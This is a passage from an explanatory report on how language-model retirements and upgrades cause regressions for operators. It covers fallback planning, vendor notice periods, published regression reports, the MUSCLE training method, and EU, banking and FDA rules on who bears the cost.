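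Going back to the old model can also cause regressions, because the shop may have adapted its prompt, code and review rules to the new one. Even without those changes, switching in one direction may cause more regressions than switching in the other. When Yu and colleagues used Llama models as graders, the regression rate was 6.7% when moving from version 3 to 3.1 but 21.8% when moving back.

Few operators change vendor when a model retires. In the open-source projects, *When the Model Retires* found that 8% of the migrations that named a new model went to another vendor, and a further 16% added a second vendor. Changing the code is part of the work. Across all migrations, the typical change added 6 lines to a product that only sends prompts, 63 to one that uses tools and 693 to one with a fine-tuned model. These counts leave out testing, contracts and privacy checks.

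Operators can also download an open model such as Qwen3-32B and run it for as long as they like, so no vendor can retire it. They then have to pay for the chips and maintain the system themselves.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Operators sometimes lose access to a model without notice. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. On 12 June, it received a US government directive that barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic announced the same day that it was disabling both models for every customer (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026).

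The directive was an export control, a legal limit on who may receive a technology. It covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. The government was concerned about a way to get around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic disputed that such a narrow weakness justified a recall.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own platform the next day, almost 19 days after the order. Customers on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services waited longer. The restored model had the stricter filter described earlier, so operators also had to repeat their refusal tests.

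Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout. An operator that had just moved from Opus 4.8 and had kept its old prompt and settings could return to that model the same evening. An operator that had deleted them would have had to rebuild them while its product was down.

The shop can prepare a fallback in advance:

1. Choose a second model and put it through the gate. If it fails on refunds, let it answer questions and pass the refunds to staff.
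2. Store the prompt, settings and tool definitions that work with it.
3. Make the model's name a setting, so that staff can change it without editing the program, and practise the change.
4. Repeat the tests every month and whenever the prompt changes. At 7 cents each, 1,000 complaints cost $70.

An older model from the same vendor is the easiest fallback to maintain, and it would have been enough in June. A second vendor also protects the shop if an order, outage or dispute affects everything the first vendor sells. The shop might reasonably start with the older model and add a second vendor if a day without the assistant would be very expensive.

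Software that can reach several vendors is not a fallback by itself. *When the Model Retires* found that projects that already had such software made smaller changes when a model retired, but 70% of those changes still came after the shutdown. The software can also hide the problem. In one project, error-handling code replaced the missing answer with a constant, so the product identified every dog as a golden retriever. The shop's code should alert staff whenever it falls back.

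### Longer notice and clearer warnings

Vendors could prevent some of these failures by giving more notice. *When the Model Retires* estimates that developers made 89% of migrations from Anthropic's models after shutdown, compared with 66% for OpenAI, which usually gives longer notice. For OpenAI's Assistants API, which had a year's notice, the figure was 13%.

The paper estimates that doubling the notice cuts the odds of a late migration by a little over 60%. If Anthropic extended its notice from 60 days to 180, the share of late migrations would fall from 89% to about 60–65%. The estimate is uncertain because it is based on 13 retirements and partly reflects other differences between the two vendors. Developers had six months to leave an early version of GPT-4 with image input, yet 97% of those migrations were late.

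The main cost to vendors of giving longer notice is the chips that keep the old model running. The paper overlooks this when it argues that longer notice would cost little because so few customers leave. Vendors could more cheaply add a warning to every API reply once a model has a retirement date, which the paper also recommends. The warning would reach the running software, whereas an email may go to a contractor who set up the account and has since left.

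A firm shutdown date probably helps too. Google gave Gemini 2.0 Flash an "earliest" shutdown date and later postponed the shutdown by two months. Developers moved away at a nearly constant rate, with no rush before either date.

### Publishing known regressions

Vendors publish release notes but, as Chishti and colleagues point out, rarely disclose regressions or provide compatibility information that software can read. A vendor cannot know that its new model will refund a whole order when one cup arrives broken. But it could run the old and new models many times on the same public questions and report how many answers got worse on each kind of task. Xu and Wu did this as outside researchers for three GPT upgrades.

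A report on regressions would need to define its measure. *MUSCLE* counts regressions as a share of all test cases, while Sheng and Lu count them as a share of only the cases the old model got right. In one of the *MUSCLE* tests, the same regressions come to 10.3% by the first measure and 14.1% by the second. The second is more useful to an operator whose staff rely on the old model's correct answers.

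A published list might also encourage vendors to fix only the problems it tests for. They could reduce this risk by changing the questions regularly or having an outside organisation keep some of them secret. The shop would still need its own tests, but it would know where to look first.

### Training a new model to keep the old one's correct answers

Vendors could also try to avoid regressions during training. *MUSCLE*, a 2024 paper by Echterhoff and colleagues, mostly at Apple, was an early attempt to do this for language models. It deals with operators who customize an open model for a task by training an adapter, a small set of extra weights. When the underlying model changes, they have to train a new adapter, and some answers get worse.

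The method trains the new adapter a second time, with the old and new adapted models as teachers. At each token of the training text, it checks whether the model in training predicts the correct next token. If the prediction is correct, the method pulls the model towards the new teacher's probabilities. If it is wrong, the method pulls it towards the old teacher's:

loss = average over tokens of [m × distance from old teacher + (1 − m) × distance from new teacher]

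Here m is 1 when the prediction is wrong and 0 when it is right, so the model keeps what it has learned and falls back on the old model's behaviour where it would otherwise fail. It also becomes more likely to repeat the old model's mistakes instead of making new ones. Echterhoff and colleagues consider this useful because people may have learned to work around the old mistakes.

Each cell in the table gives the result of ordinary training, then the result with *MUSCLE*. Regressions are a share of all questions.

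| Task | Upgrade | Regressions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the likeliest ending | Llama 1 → 2 | 10.3% → 6.1% | 72.9% → 79.5% |
| Choosing the likeliest ending | Phi 1.5 → 2 | 3.1% → 3.3% | 78.0% → 77.9% |
| School mathematics | Llama 1 → 2 | 8.5% → 7.6% | 33.1% → 36.7% |
| School mathematics | Phi 1.5 → 2 | 5.9% → 4.2% | 48.2% → 50.7% |
| School mathematics | Phi 1 → 1.5 | 2.0% → 2.0% | 30.0% → 27.0% |

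The first row has the best result, a 41% cut in regressions. Part of that cut comes from higher accuracy, since a model that makes fewer mistakes has fewer chances to regress. But total mistakes fell by only 24%, so the method also specifically protected the old model's correct answers.

The method worked best when the two models were about equally accurate. When the old model was very weak, as Phi 1 was at mathematics, copying it lowered accuracy and prevented almost no regressions. The method may also pass on the old model's biases. The paper did not test it on upgrades that change the tokenizer, as several of the upgrades described earlier did.

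Only the vendor could apply this method to a closed model, as with the training penalty that Bansal and colleagues proposed. The vendor would have to protect thousands of products without knowing their requirements, and results on four known tasks with small models from 2023 do not show that this is possible.

Later work has mostly tackled narrower problems. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) deals with classifiers that must learn new categories. Its method is meant to preserve the margin by which the model chose the right answer in the old categories, since a slight change can reverse an answer chosen by a small margin. Protecting the old categories can make the model learn the new ones less well.

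*Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes a method for training a model to decline questions it cannot answer, using separate test images to limit how many correct answers the model loses in the process. It also describes earlier research that set a maximum regression rate as a condition of training. A vendor could apply the same idea at release by refusing to ship a model that exceeds a stated rate on any important group of tasks.

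### What law and supervision require

The EU's AI Act gives operators a right to some information. Since August 2025, Article 53 has required vendors of general-purpose models to keep documentation up to date and give it to companies that intend to build the models into their own AI systems. The documentation must enable those companies to understand the model's capabilities and limitations. Annex XII sets the minimum contents, including the model's intended tasks, the format and maximum size of its inputs and outputs, and the technical means needed to integrate it.

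Neither text requires a vendor to compare a model with its predecessor, list regressions or keep the old model available for a minimum time. An operator could reasonably argue that a serious known regression is a limitation and therefore belongs in the documentation, but this is not explicit in the article.

In SR 11-7, guidance issued in 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency told US banks to validate the models they buy as well as those they build, and to plan for a vendor's model becoming unavailable. The guidance predates large language models, and supervisors can replace it, so a bank should confirm which version applies and whether it covers generative AI.

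Makers of medical devices can get some changes approved in advance. Section 515C of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act allows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to authorise a predetermined change control plan along with a device. The maker can then carry out the planned changes without a new application for each. In guidance finalised in December 2024, the FDA asks makers of devices that use AI to describe the planned changes, explain how they will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks.

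Such a plan suits a maker that retrains its own model. A maker that depends on a hosted language model would find it harder to describe a successor the vendor has not yet announced. If the replacement falls outside the plan, the maker may need a new authorisation, which could take longer than the vendor's notice period.

Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, points out that a regulated product may need a new assessment, or a report to the regulator, if a vendor's update significantly changes how the product behaves. Operators of such products may value a few months of extra notice more than a lower price.

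### Who should pay for the work

The strongest reason to leave the cost with operators is that only they know what their products must do. A vendor could not have written the shop's rule about broken cups, for example. If vendors had to pay for every regression, they might release improvements more slowly or charge everyone more, including customers who do not mind small changes. Operators can also choose how much stability to buy, for example by running an open model or paying for dedicated capacity.

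The vendor, however, chooses the retirement date, knows how it trained both models, and can test once for everyone. The shop's test of 1,000 complaints, with 100 of them repeated 50 times, cost $1,065 before any staff time. If 10,000 operators each ran the same test, they would spend more than $10 million, partly to find the same changes. Small operators are the least able to pay and have almost no influence over the terms. Competition may not correct this, since so few of them leave the vendor when a model retires.

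The fairest way to divide the costs is according to what each side can know. Operators should pay to test their own requirements, and vendors should pay to disclose what they change and give people time to respond. Vendors already produce much of this information for their migration guides and system cards, so publishing it in a form that allows comparison should cost far less than supporting every old model indefinitely.

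An operator can ask for the following before it signs a contract or adopts a model:

- the earliest possible retirement date, and a notice period at least as long as the operator's own migration takes;
- a warning in API replies once the model has a retirement date;
- a list of changed defaults, in a form that software can read;
- test results for the old and new models by type of task, including the tasks that got worse and the number of runs;
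- notice of changes to filters, routing and other systems around a snapshot;
- a price for keeping the old model after its retirement date.

A bank or hospital group may be able to write these into a contract. The shop probably has to accept standard terms, but it can compare vendors on the same points and give the answers some weight alongside price and test scores.
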